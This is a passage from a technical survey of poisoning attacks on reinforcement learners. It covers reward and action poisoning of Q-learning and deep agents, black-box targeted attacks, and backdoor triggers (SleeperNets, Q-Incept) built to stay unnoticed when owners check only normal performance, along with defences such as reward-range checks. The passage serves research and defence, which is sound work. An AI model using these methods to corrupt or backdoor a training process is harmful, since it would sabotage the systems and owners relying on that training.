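$$J \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\,\Big[\,k\,H\,|S| \;+\; D_\varepsilon\,\big(|A|/\varepsilon\big)^{k}\,\Big],$$

where $k$ is the number of target states, $H$ the maximum length of an episode and $D_\varepsilon$ the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. The second term in the brackets covers the time spent leading the learner around. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every additional target state multiplies it by 20. The bound is therefore polynomial in the number of states only if the attacker cares about very few of them, and if travel times are polynomial too, as they are in grid worlds.

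The simulations were much more favourable to the attacker than the bound. Over 100,000 steps in the corridor, a fixed attack with $\Delta = 0.2$ left the learner off target for about 9,430 steps, and the fast attack with $\Delta = 1$ for about 30. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack at the same limit, $\Delta = 2$, on chains of 3 to 12 states. The number of steps off target grew exponentially with the length of the chain under the best fixed attack they found, but linearly under the fast attack. At $\Delta = 0.1$, however, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones.

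The figure of 30 steps doesn't measure how much the attacker changes the rewards in total. Unpoisoned rewards keep pulling the Q-values back even after the learner has adopted the target policy, so the attacker has to change the reward again whenever the next update would otherwise make the learner abandon that policy.

### The attacker's own decision process

Each false reward affects what the learner does next, and so the attacker's later opportunities. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the attacker's task as a second MDP. Its state is the learner's latest experience and entire Q-table, its actions are the possible reward changes, and the attacker's penalty depends on how far the Q-table is from giving the target policy. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) had already described attacks on bandits this way, with the learner's running statistics as the state.

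The attacker can then use reinforcement learning to find an attack. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. In four tests, TD3 alone never taught the learner every target action, probably because it explored too little to find the rarely visited target states. When they started TD3 from the fast adaptive attack, it shortened that attack from about 30 steps to 13 in the corridor, and from 1,000 steps to about 500 in one of two tests on a 10-by-10 grid.

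McMahan and colleagues obtain exact solutions by starting with a simpler victim whose policy is fixed. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) had used an MDP to plan attacks on such a victim's actions. McMahan and colleagues cover all four channels together by giving the attacker one turn per channel in each step. On each turn, the attacker sees what has happened so far in the step and picks a replacement from the permitted set. The attacker receives its own reward only on every fourth turn, so the discount factor per turn is $\gamma^{1/4}$, or about 0.974 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

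The number of states in this MDP is roughly the product of the numbers of environment states, observations, actions and possible rewards. Ordinary planning methods can therefore find the best attack in polynomial time, for any combination of the four channels, if the rewards have finitely many possible values or the attacker doesn't change them. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of samples, as long as the victim follows the same policy in every episode.

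But a fixed policy does not respond to rewards, so false rewards can change only the victim's recorded score. To cover victims that respond to their past, McMahan and colleagues add the victim's memory to the attacker's state. The planning time is then polynomial in the size of a table that lists the victim's choices for every possible memory. For a learner, this table may be extremely large. The corridor learner's Q-table has only eight entries, but even if each is rounded to one of 100 levels, there are $10^{16}$ possible Q-tables. The polynomial-time result is therefore of little practical use for poisoning a learner.

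Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, use this kind of rounding on a related problem. Their attacker is an opponent in a repeated game who knows the other players' Q-learning algorithm and plans its moves based on their Q-values. Those moves affect the other players' rewards directly, so the opponent doesn't need to falsify anything.

McMahan and colleagues also model defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the attack that serves the attacker best. The victim anticipates this and chooses the policy that does best against that response. A solution to this game allows for every attack in the permitted set, unlike a defence designed against one known attack, which can fail when someone invents another.

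How hard the game is to solve depends mainly on whether the attacker can falsify what the victim observes. If it can, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. If the victim always sees the true state and the task has a fixed length, the victim can solve the game in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step, again provided that the rewards have finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them. For each action, the victim works out the attacker's best reply, and it picks the action with the best resulting outcome. Randomising would not help, because the attacker sees each action before replying.

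They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with patches of lava, where the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. The usual shortest route scored 3 points without an attack, −100 when the attacker falsified the victim's position, and −160 when the attacker changed its actions. The route planned as a defence passed between the two regions and still scored 3. But the victim knew the map and where the attacker could interfere, which a learner starting from nothing would not know.

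### Learning the environment from its victims

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) argues that attacks like Zhang and colleagues' require knowing the environment's parameters, which are hard to obtain outside small problems. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement with an attack called U2. Their attacker starts without knowing the rewards, the transitions or the learning algorithm, and cannot look inside the learner. However, it sees every state, action and true reward, and it is given the lists of states and actions, the discount factor and the noise level.

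U2 needs a series of learners that act in the same environment one after another, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a user. The attacker uses the first learners to explore the environment and attacks the rest. During exploration, the attacker replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. This makes all actions equally good, but a learner that reliably finds near-optimal policies has to try each action often enough to rule out that it is slightly better or worse than the others. If the learner can get within $\alpha$ of the best policy, the guaranteed number of tries grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so the attacker gets more data from better learners.

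The attacker estimates a range of plausible environments from the true rewards and transitions it observes, and chooses penalties large enough for all of them. In the bandit where action A's average reward is 1.0 and action B's is 0.6, an attacker with full knowledge needs a penalty of 0.6 on A to make B better by 0.2. If the attacker knows each average only to within 0.1, A's might be as high as 1.1 and B's as low as 0.5, so the penalty has to be 0.8. The attacker stops exploring once it is certain that its penalties are at most a chosen amount $m$ above those it would choose with full knowledge.

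Rakhsha and colleagues define the cost as an average per step, made up of the change to the reward and a fixed charge $\lambda$ whenever the learner is off target. For $L$ learners that each take $T$ steps, the bound has the form

$$\text{average cost} \;\lesssim\; \frac{k_0}{L}\,C \;+\; \big(\Delta^*_{\max}+\lambda+m\big)\,\frac{N(T)}{T}.$$

Here $k_0$ bounds the number of learners used for exploration, $C$ is their cost per step, $\Delta^*_{\max}$ is the largest penalty under full knowledge, and $N(T)$ is the number of clearly suboptimal actions a learner may take. $N(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, and $k_0$ grows only as $\log L$. With many learners and long runs, the average cost therefore tends to zero, as it does for an attacker with full knowledge.

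The attacker changes the first few learners' rewards throughout their training. For a bound that holds with 80% probability, $k_0$ is at least about 24, so the theorem doesn't help someone attacking a single news app. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability, and that learners get very close to the best policy within their $T$ steps. If some policy spends only 5% of its discounted time in some state, learners must get within 0.018 of the optimal value.

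The proof also requires a lot of data. With four states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a thousand learners, and rewards that range over one unit with noise of about the same size, it requires at least 14 billion observations of every action in every state to ensure that $m$ is at most 0.1. An attacker may need far fewer in practice, and one who has already observed many undisturbed learners can skip the exploration.

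### Changing only the actions

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who can change the learner's actions before they reach the environment but cannot change the rewards. The attacker leaves the target action alone and replaces any other action with the worst one available. The learner attributes the bad result to the action it chose, and gradually learns to choose the target action.

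If the news app has only local news (clicked 60% of the time) and gossip (40%), the attacker cannot make gossip win by swapping stories, because showing gossip in place of local news only makes the two look equally good. The attack works if there is a third kind of story with a click rate of 10%. Whenever the app chooses local news, the attacker shows the third kind instead, so local news appears to have a click rate of 10%. Liu and Lai therefore assume that in every state the target action is better than the worst action by at least some positive amount $\Delta_{\min}$, which is 0.3 here.

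An attacker can also swap the best action with the target action. This makes any target look optimal, but the attacker has to intervene at almost every step, and the owner loses nothing because the environment still receives the best action.

An attacker who knows the environment makes at most $\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ swaps in expectation, where $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is an upper bound on the learner's regret over $T$ steps. For a news app whose regret is at most 2,000 over a million displays, this bound is about 6,700 swaps.

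Without that knowledge, the attacker has to find the worst actions during the attack. Liu and Lai's method, LCB-H, also leaves target actions unchanged. When the learner picks any other action in an episode of $H$ steps, the attacker usually substitutes the target action. With probability $1/H$, it instead substitutes the action that could plausibly be the worst, judged by the lower end of a confidence interval. Actions with little data have wide intervals, so the attacker tries them too.

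The attacker substitutes the target action so often because it needs to estimate how much each action is worth when the target policy follows. It makes these estimates from episodes that contain other substitutions, and they would be extremely noisy if those substitutions were frequent. When the other substitutions have a probability of $1/H$, the correction factor applied to any episode stays below $e$, about 2.7. But a non-target action then looks worse than the target by only $1/H$ of the true difference, so the learner takes longer to stop choosing it.

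The attacker's estimate of which action is worst can change, so the learner faces an environment that shifts between episodes. Liu and Lai's general theorem therefore assumes that the learner has low "dynamic regret", meaning regret measured against the best policy for each separate episode. This is a stronger assumption than ordinary no-regret learning. For UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that favours little-tried actions, they prove directly that the number of swaps grows only logarithmically with $T$.

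In a test, LCB-H attacked three algorithms for a billion episodes in an environment with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode. The number of swaps grew roughly as $\log T$ and nearly matched that of an attacker with full knowledge who also used the worst action with probability $1/H$. The general theorem's bound is too loose to predict this result. Its exploration term alone is $307\,|S||A|H^4\log(2|S||A|T/p)/\Delta_{\min}^2$, where $p$ sets the chance of failure. Average rewards in the test lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so $\Delta_{\min}$ was at most 0.6 and the term comes to more than 12 billion swaps, which exceeds the 10 billion steps in the run.

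The attacks compare as follows, with constants left out of the cost rates:

| Attack | Knowledge at the start | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adaptive attack, on rewards | Environment, learning algorithm and Q-table | $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learning, large changes allowed, few target states | Steps off target: polynomial in the number of states |
| U2, on rewards | Lists of states and actions, discount factor, noise level | Many successive no-regret learners, every state reachable under every policy | Average per step: $(\log L)/L + N(T)/T$ |
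| Worst-action attack, on actions | Environment | No-regret learner, target better than the worst action | Swaps: $\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| LCB-H, on actions | Target policy only | Low dynamic regret, target better than the worst action | Swaps: $H\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min} + \lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert H^4(\log T)/\Delta_{\min}^2$ |

Both U2 and LCB-H work with tables of states and actions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also estimate an unknown environment before attacking it, and their setting allows features instead of tables, but they support that version mainly with experiments.

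When several learners share an environment, extra knowledge may not be enough. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, construct games in which an attacker with full information cannot efficiently impose the target policy by changing only rewards or only actions, at least if the attack ignores the past. An attacker who can change both succeeds at sublinear cost without prior knowledge of the game or the algorithms, if given the target policy. They call this attacker "gray-box", although it would be "black-box" under the definition in their 2021 paper. In the 2023 paper, a black-box attacker also has to find out which policy to aim for.

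## Do the attacks work on deep reinforcement learning?

Most of the attacks so far calculate a false reward for every state and action, so the attacker needs a list of the states and actions. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use for tests, has a state of 11 continuous numbers. Rounding each number to ten levels still leaves $10^{11}$ states. Rakhsha and colleagues needed 0.61 seconds to calculate a reward attack on 100 states. Even if that time grew only in proportion to the number of states, calculating an attack on Hopper would take about 19 years.

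The proofs have a gap too. They turn a regret bound into a limit on how often the learner departs from the target policy, but theorists do not understand deep algorithms well enough to supply such a bound. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put an assumption in its place. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy the learner finds in $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ the optimal policy, and $V$ a policy's expected reward per episode. In an environment that does not change during training, they assume that, with probability at least $1-p$,

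$$V^{\pi_0}\ \ge\ V^{\pi^*}-\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a_t,\pi^*(s_t)\big)\ \le\ \kappa ,$$

where $\eta$, $\kappa$ and $p$ are small. The distance $d$ compares the learner's action with the optimal one. If the actions are discrete, $d$ is 0 when the two match and 1 otherwise. If they are continuous, it is the distance between them as a fraction of the largest possible distance.

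The learner is assumed to find a nearly optimal policy and to act much like the optimal one for most of its training. An attacker who uses a fixed false reward function gives the learner an unchanging environment, so the assumption applies under attack too. If the actions are discrete and the attacker doesn't change the rewards for actions that are optimal under the false function, the expected number of changed rewards is at most about $(\kappa+p)T$.

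This assumption is stronger than requiring a good score, because when two actions are nearly tied, a learner can earn almost the maximum score and still take the second-best action half the time. The earlier theorems handled near-ties by requiring a margin between policies, which here is implicit in $\kappa$. The assumption does not give a sublinear attack cost, since $(\kappa+p)T$ grows in proportion to $T$ unless $\kappa$ and $p$ shrink as $T$ grows. Whether a real algorithm satisfies the assumption in a poisoned environment is an empirical question.

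### Choosing which updates to poison

The deep learners described so far estimate Q-values. Policy-gradient methods instead train a network that outputs a probability for each action, and each update raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. "On-policy" versions, such as the popular PPO, collect a batch of experience with the current policy, use it for an update and then discard it.

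Sun, Huo and Huang designed VA2C-P, an attack on deep reinforcement learners, in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. The attacker sees each batch before the learner uses it, but can alter only a limited number of batches. The root-mean-square change to a batch's rewards cannot exceed a set limit. If that limit is 1 and the batch has 1,000 steps, the attacker can change every reward by 1, or a single reward by about 32.

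To decide when to attack, the attacker simulates two updates for every batch, one with the true rewards and one with the most harmful false rewards it can find. It then measures how much the resulting policies differ. If the attacker can still poison a tenth of the remaining batches, it poisons a batch only when this difference is among the largest tenth seen so far. Sun and colleagues base this rule on the stability radius of an update, which is the smallest change to a batch that would shift the next policy by a given amount.

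To decide how to attack, the attacker trains its own network to predict future reward, using the true rewards, which the learner may never see. Immediate rewards would be a poor guide, because pushing the learner towards a low one could lead it to a better state. The attacker still plans only one update ahead, because the later batches do not exist yet.

The attacker does not know the environment. In the white-box version, it can read the learner's policy network. In the black-box version, it cannot read the network, but it knows which algorithm the learner uses and trains an imitation of the learner on the same batches.

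Sun and colleagues tested four policy-gradient algorithms on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making robots run. VA2C-P lowered the learner's reward more than random changes did, and in almost all cases more than the same method applied to randomly chosen batches. Random changes sometimes raised the learner's reward. The black-box version also worked, but it did less damage than the white-box one. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, the attack also taught learners a very simple target policy of always going right.

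Xu and colleagues later compared the black-box version of VA2C-P with a simpler attack of their own, under the same root-mean-square limit of 1. The victim was a PPO learner controlling Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Its average reward per episode during training was 30.07 without an attack, 25.49 under VA2C-P and 14.75 under the simpler attack. Over 600 episodes, VA2C-P took 7,050 seconds of computation and the simpler attack took 136. The comparison covers only one task and one algorithm, and that implementation of PPO learned rather badly even without an attack, so the results don't show which attack is better in general.

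VA2C-P needs a whole batch before it changes anything, so it cannot attack a learner that uses each reward as soon as it arrives. An appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper applies it to SAC, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, so Xu and colleagues slightly overstate its limits when they describe it as restricted to on-policy learners. But the attacker in that appendix has a lot of access, since it can alter each sample that the learner draws from the buffer.

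### Penalising arbitrary actions

Xu and colleagues call their approach an "adversarial MDP attack", where the adversarial MDP is the original environment with a fixed false reward function. This differs from the adversarial MDPs described earlier, in which the true rewards change from episode to episode. The attacker sees each state, action and reward but does not know the environment or the learner's algorithm, and has little memory or computing power. It has no target policy and aims to make the best policy the learner ever finds as bad as possible.

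Some obvious attacks achieve little. If all episodes have the same length, lowering rewards at random moments reduces every policy's total reward by the same amount on average, so the best policy stays the best. Reversing the sign of every reward would make the worst policy look best, but the attacker would have to change the reward at every step. When Xu and colleagues limited this attack to 1% of steps, a TD3 learner on Hopper still found a policy that scored 3,157, compared with 3,502 without an attack.

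The "action evasion" attack randomly generates a policy and penalises the learner whenever it takes the action that policy would take, or one close to it. The learner therefore comes to avoid one arbitrary action in each state. The attacker doesn't know which actions matter, but in a long task some of the penalised ones are likely to be essential. Suppose a maze has ten junctions, each with four directions, only one of which leads to the exit. The chance that the attack penalises none of the ten correct turns is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%.

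In an open room, the learner could walk around any forbidden step. For tasks like this, Xu and colleagues propose an "action inducing" attack, which penalises every action except those close to what the random policy would choose. This teaches the learner to copy a policy that is probably useless.

They tested both attacks on eight simulated tasks with six algorithms. The score is that of the best policy found at any point in training, which is a demanding test, since it allows the owner to keep a good early version. The averages over ten runs on Hopper were:

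| Limit on share of steps changed | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,502 | 3,502 | 3,496 | 3,496 |
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 159 | 963 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 23 | 1,501 | 55 | 2,901 |

False rewards in 6,000 of the 600,000 training steps were enough to ruin TD3. The action-inducing attack was less effective with the larger budget, perhaps by chance, since some scores varied widely between runs.

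The budget looks less modest given how large each change could be. Each penalty on Hopper was 25, while a policy that scores 3,500 in a 1,000-step episode earns 3.5 per step on average. Across the eight tasks, the limit on the change at each step was about three to seven times the gap in average reward per step between the best and worst policies.

The attacks also failed in a few cases, such as LunarLander (the spacecraft task) with a variant of deep Q-learning called dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues suggest that the learner may not satisfy their assumption there. Action evasion worked much better than action inducing against one algorithm on HalfCheetah, a running robot, but action inducing worked better against another algorithm on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. An attacker who knows nothing about the environment can't tell in advance which attack to use,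 though Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues have since proposed a test of which environments are vulnerable.

Knowing a good policy helps the attacker much more. In the Swimmer comparison, forbidding the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one cut the learner's average reward from 14.75 to −2.16. However, the attacker would need such a policy before the learner starts training.

### Steering a deep learner to a target policy

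In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) use a fixed false reward function to impose a target policy. They had described the attack two years earlier in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For a target policy $\pi_\dagger$, the false reward is

$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\Delta\, d\big(a,\pi_\dagger(s)\big).$$

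With discrete actions, the attacker subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward whenever the learner departs from the target. With continuous actions, the penalty grows with the distance from the target action. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but it is not adaptive in the sense used so far, because the false reward function never changes.

Like Rakhsha and colleagues' online attack, it leaves the rewards for target actions alone, but it uses a single penalty, $\Delta$, instead of calculating one for each state and action. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can still apply this penalty, but can't tell whether it is large enough. In the earlier stay-or-leave example, the attacker needed a penalty of more than 4 to make the learner stay. A penalty of 3 would fail, and a penalty of 20 would change the reward for each departure by about five times as much as necessary.

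If $\Delta$ is large enough and the learner satisfies a version of the assumption above, the average distance from the target is at most $\kappa+p$ and the attack cost is at most $(\kappa+p)T\Delta$. Xu and Singh also prove that, among false reward functions that change each reward by at most $\Delta\,d(a,\pi_\dagger(s))$, this one gives the target policy the largest margin over the next-best policy.

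The gradual penalty matters for robots, whose actions are continuous. If the attacker instead subtracted a flat amount from the reward for every action outside a small circle around the target, the learner might never find the circle, because nearby actions would be penalized as much as distant ones. A larger circle would be easier to find, but the learner could then settle anywhere inside it.

The results below come from the 2023 version. "Random" targets are randomly generated policies, and "expert" targets are the best policies that an efficient algorithm could learn.

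| Task and learner | $\Delta$ | Target | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| | | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| | | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| | | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
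| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| | | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

Acrobot (a swinging two-link arm) and CartPole (the pole task) have discrete actions, so distance in these tasks is the share of steps on which the learner did not take the target action. The attack worked very well on Acrobot. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the learner's average action was still nearly a third of the maximum distance from the expert's.

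Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited, but some are large compared with the true rewards. The expert policies scored 3,562 on Hopper and 4,622 on Walker2d, or about 3.6 and 4.6 per step over a full episode of 1,000 steps. To impose these policies, the attacker changed the rewards by an average of 4.2 per step on Hopper and 9.0 on Walker2d, which is more than the expert policies' average reward in both cases. Producing the expert policies also required training in the environment, which an attacker without access to it could not do.

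The effect of an attack can continue after the attack ends. In one test on MountainCar, the attacker could change each reward by up to 3, and the changes could add up to at most 0.3 times the number of training steps. An attack that rewards target actions as well as penalising the others changes the reward by 3 at every step, so it reaches the limit after a tenth of training, and true rewards then correct the learner fairly quickly. The adaptive target attack leaves rewards unchanged when the learner takes the target action, so it can continue for longer. Even after it reaches the limit, the learner recovers slowly because it rarely tries the actions that the attacker made look bad.

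Xu and Singh also compared their attack with VA2C-P on Swimmer, using a PPO learner, a simple target policy and the same limit on changes within a batch. The two attacks were about equally effective, although VA2C-P had white-box knowledge and took about 50 times as long to compute. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) extended black-box poisoning to deep learners that train on a fixed log.

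### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

A backdoor attack trains the network to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a camera image. The network can treat a state with the trigger as a different state and learn to act differently there without changing its usual behaviour. The attacker therefore adds the trigger to a small share of training observations and falsifies the rewards on those steps so that one target action looks best.

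This requires control over observations as well as rewards. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes that the attacker has broken into the computer on which the agent trains. The attacker wants the agent to take the target action whenever the trigger appears, whatever the consequences. The attacker also wants it to perform as well as an unpoisoned agent the rest of the time, so an owner who checks only its normal performance would notice nothing.

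Earlier attacks, including TrojDRL and BadRL, used fixed false rewards on triggered steps: $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. Rathbun and colleagues prove that no choice of $c$ achieves both aims in every MDP. Their follow-up paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can take either a good action, after which it receives 1 at every later step, or the target action, which ends the episode with no reward.

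With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards that follow the good action are worth 99. The target action is worth more on a triggered step only if $c > 99-c$, so $c$ must be above 49.5. With a discount factor of 0.999, $c$ must be above 499.5. A value of $c$ that works in one environment can therefore fail in another that differs only in its discount factor.

A very large $c$ causes a different problem. If the trigger appears on 1% of steps and the agent has learned to collect a reward of 50 each time, every extra step brings an average of 0.5 in false reward. The agent may then take a slow route to its goal to encounter more triggers, which hurts its normal performance.

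SleeperNets avoids both problems by adjusting the false reward to the situation. On a triggered step, the attacker cancels the value of whatever follows, so that the target action is worth 1 and any other action 0. The attacker also corrects the reward on the step before, so that the trigger doesn't affect the value of ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for these false rewards only if it takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is optimal for the true task everywhere else. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the exact values and that the trigger never occurs naturally. In practice, the attacker waits until an episode ends and estimates the values from the rewards that followed each step.

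Rathbun and colleagues tested their attack on PPO agents in six simulated tasks, covering driving, robot navigation, Bitcoin trading and Atari games. The agents took the target action on 100% of triggered steps in every task, and earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's reward. In Highway Merge, a driving task, agents took the target action on 57.2% of triggered steps under another attack, TrojDRL, and on 0.2% under a third, BadRL. Rathbun and colleagues used weaker versions of these two attacks, to match what their own attacker could do. For example, TrojDRL could not override the agent's actions.

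### When false rewards must look possible

SleeperNets can require very large changes to rewards. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, it gives the good action a reward of −99 on a triggered step, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rathbun and colleagues point out that simply flagging any reward outside the natural range would catch this without false alarms. Many implementations also clip rewards to a fixed range before learning from them, which removes most of the attacker's change even if nobody is looking for an attack.

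If the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the target action is worth at most 1 on a triggered step, while the good action is still worth 99. Changing the rewards on triggered steps therefore cannot make the target action worth more than the good one. TrojDRL can also force the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this does not help because the action still looks worse to the agent.

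The same check would expose some of the attacks without triggers. In MountainCar, every true reward is −1, so when Xu and colleagues subtract 2.5, the learner receives −3.5, a reward the game never gives.

Rathbun and colleagues' new attack, Q-Incept, keeps the rewards within range by also falsifying the record of the agent's actions. The attacker looks for steps on which the agent did well, adds the trigger, and records the target action in place of the real one. The agent then credits the target action with an outcome that a better action produced. In the example, the target action appears to be worth $1+99=100$, which is 1 more than the good action.

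Q-Incept also changes the stored record of the learner's actions, so it is not purely reward poisoning. Sun and colleagues point out that a learner chooses its own actions, so it can easily detect a change to the record. Q-Incept therefore depends on nobody comparing the record with the actions the learner chose.

With all false rewards kept within the range of the true rewards seen so far, the agents took the target action on these shares of triggered steps:

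| Task | Share of training steps with trigger | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

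SleeperNets had succeeded every time in Highway Merge when its rewards could be any size. Limiting the size of the rewards made almost no difference in Breakout, where the target action was to stand still, which usually does the player no harm. In CAGE-2, Q-Incept's success rate fell below 5% when it didn't edit the action record.

Highway Merge was the hardest task for Q-Incept. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and the target action often causes a crash that ends the episode. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to use features like these to make an environment harder to poison.

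## When is reward poisoning too costly to succeed?

Some environments make reward poisoning difficult even when the learner has no special defence. Rewards may have a minimum value, which limits how bad the attacker can make an action look. A learner may also generalise between actions, so that lowering one action's value raises another's. The attacker can often overcome both obstacles by changing the rewards for the target policy's own actions, but must then keep changing them throughout training.

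### Rewards with a fixed range

Rangi and colleagues use a small example to show the effect of limiting rewards to a fixed range. A learner moves between two rooms in episodes of two steps. Staying gives an average reward of 0.25 in the left room and 0.6 in the right room, and moving gives a reward of 1 from either. The attacker wants the learner to always stay. Every reward the learner sees must lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker leaves the rewards for staying unchanged to keep the attack cost sublinear.

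From the left room, staying twice is worth 0.5. Moving and then staying is worth the false reward for moving plus 0.6. The false reward can't go below 0, so moving is worth at least 0.6 and the attack falls short by 0.1, however much the attacker knows. A false reward of 0 for moving would have been enough in a one-step task, but here moving also leads to a later reward that the attacker has agreed not to change.

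Whether the attacker can practically lower that reward depends on where episodes start. If some start in the right room, a learner that obeys the attacker collects the 0.6 in all of those, so the attacker would have to lower it every time. If all episodes start in the left room, an obedient learner never sees the right room, and the attacker could set the rewards there to 0 with little poisoning. Rangi and colleagues' rule excludes this option because it forbids changing the rewards for target actions in any state.

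Changing only the learner's actions fails in the same two rooms. When the learner tries to move from the left room, the attacker can let it move, which is worth 1.6, or make it stay, which is worth the same 0.5 as choosing to stay. At best, the attacker can make trying to move and choosing to stay equally valuable. Liu and Lai exclude such cases by assuming that some action is worse than the target, and they acknowledge that without this assumption their attack may fail or have linear cost.

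An attacker who can change both rewards and actions succeeds. Whenever the learner chooses an action other than the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. A learner that tries to leave the left room therefore stays there and loses 0.25 each time. If its regret in the poisoned environment is at most 2,000, it can choose non-target actions at most 8,000 times.

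In general, the number of departures is at most the regret divided by the smallest average reward of any target action. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. Against learners whose regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, the attack's cost also grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Rangi and colleagues argue that no attack can improve on this rate against all such learners. One existing robust algorithm has regret of about $\sqrt{T}+C^2$ under total corruption $C$, so it still learns the truly best policy if $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

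If false rewards have no lower limit, an attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone. Rangi and colleagues give an attack for this case that doesn't require learning the transition probabilities. The attacker assumes that the target action leads to the worst possible future and any other action to the best, and makes the penalty large enough to outweigh the difference. In a ten-step episode with average rewards between 0 and 1, a different action on the first step may need a false reward about 9 below the target action's. The attack works on a single learner at a cost of order $\sqrt{T}$, but a fixed range of rewards would rule out such penalties.

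A fixed range doesn't protect every environment. If staying in the right room gave a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the attacker could make moving from the left room look worth only 0.4, and the attack would work.

### Actions that share features

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found a different obstacle in linear bandits, where each action has a list of features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the weights, so a reward for one action also changes its reward estimates for other actions.

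In their example, both true weights are 1:

| Action | Features | True average reward | Apparent reward if the first weight is $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rival X | (1, 2) | 3 | $2+\alpha$ |
| Rival Y | (−1, 2) | 1 | $2-\alpha$ |

If the attack works, almost all the learner's data comes from the target action, whose rewards are nearly all genuine, so the learner estimates the second weight correctly. The attacker can influence the first weight, but lowering it raises rival Y's apparent reward by as much as it reduces rival X's. The two apparent rewards always add up to 4, so at least one rival looks at least twice as good as the target. Without rival Y, the attacker could set $\alpha=-2$, which makes rival X look worthless.

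An ordinary bandit lacks this obstacle, because every action has a feature of its own.

An environment is unattackable if at least one no-regret learner in it resists every sublinear attack. Here that learner is LinUCB, which estimates the weights and adds a bonus for uncertainty. A learner that ignored the features and averaged each of the three actions' rewards separately could also be no-regret, but an attacker could control it with a sublinear attack by reporting 0 for both rivals. Resistance therefore depends on whether the learner uses the features, as well as on the environment.

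Wang and colleagues also attack learners without knowing the true weights. The attacker first uses invented rewards to make the target look best, then estimates the target's true reward while the learner keeps choosing it, and finally bases its false rewards on that estimate. Over $T$ rounds, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of order $T^{3/4}$ against LinUCB and $T^{4/5}$ against an algorithm designed to withstand corruption. For a million rounds, these totals are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

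### A test for linear MDPs

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this analysis to environments with many states. In a linear MDP, each pair of state and action has $d$ features, written $\phi(s,a)$, which determine both the average reward and the chances of each next state:

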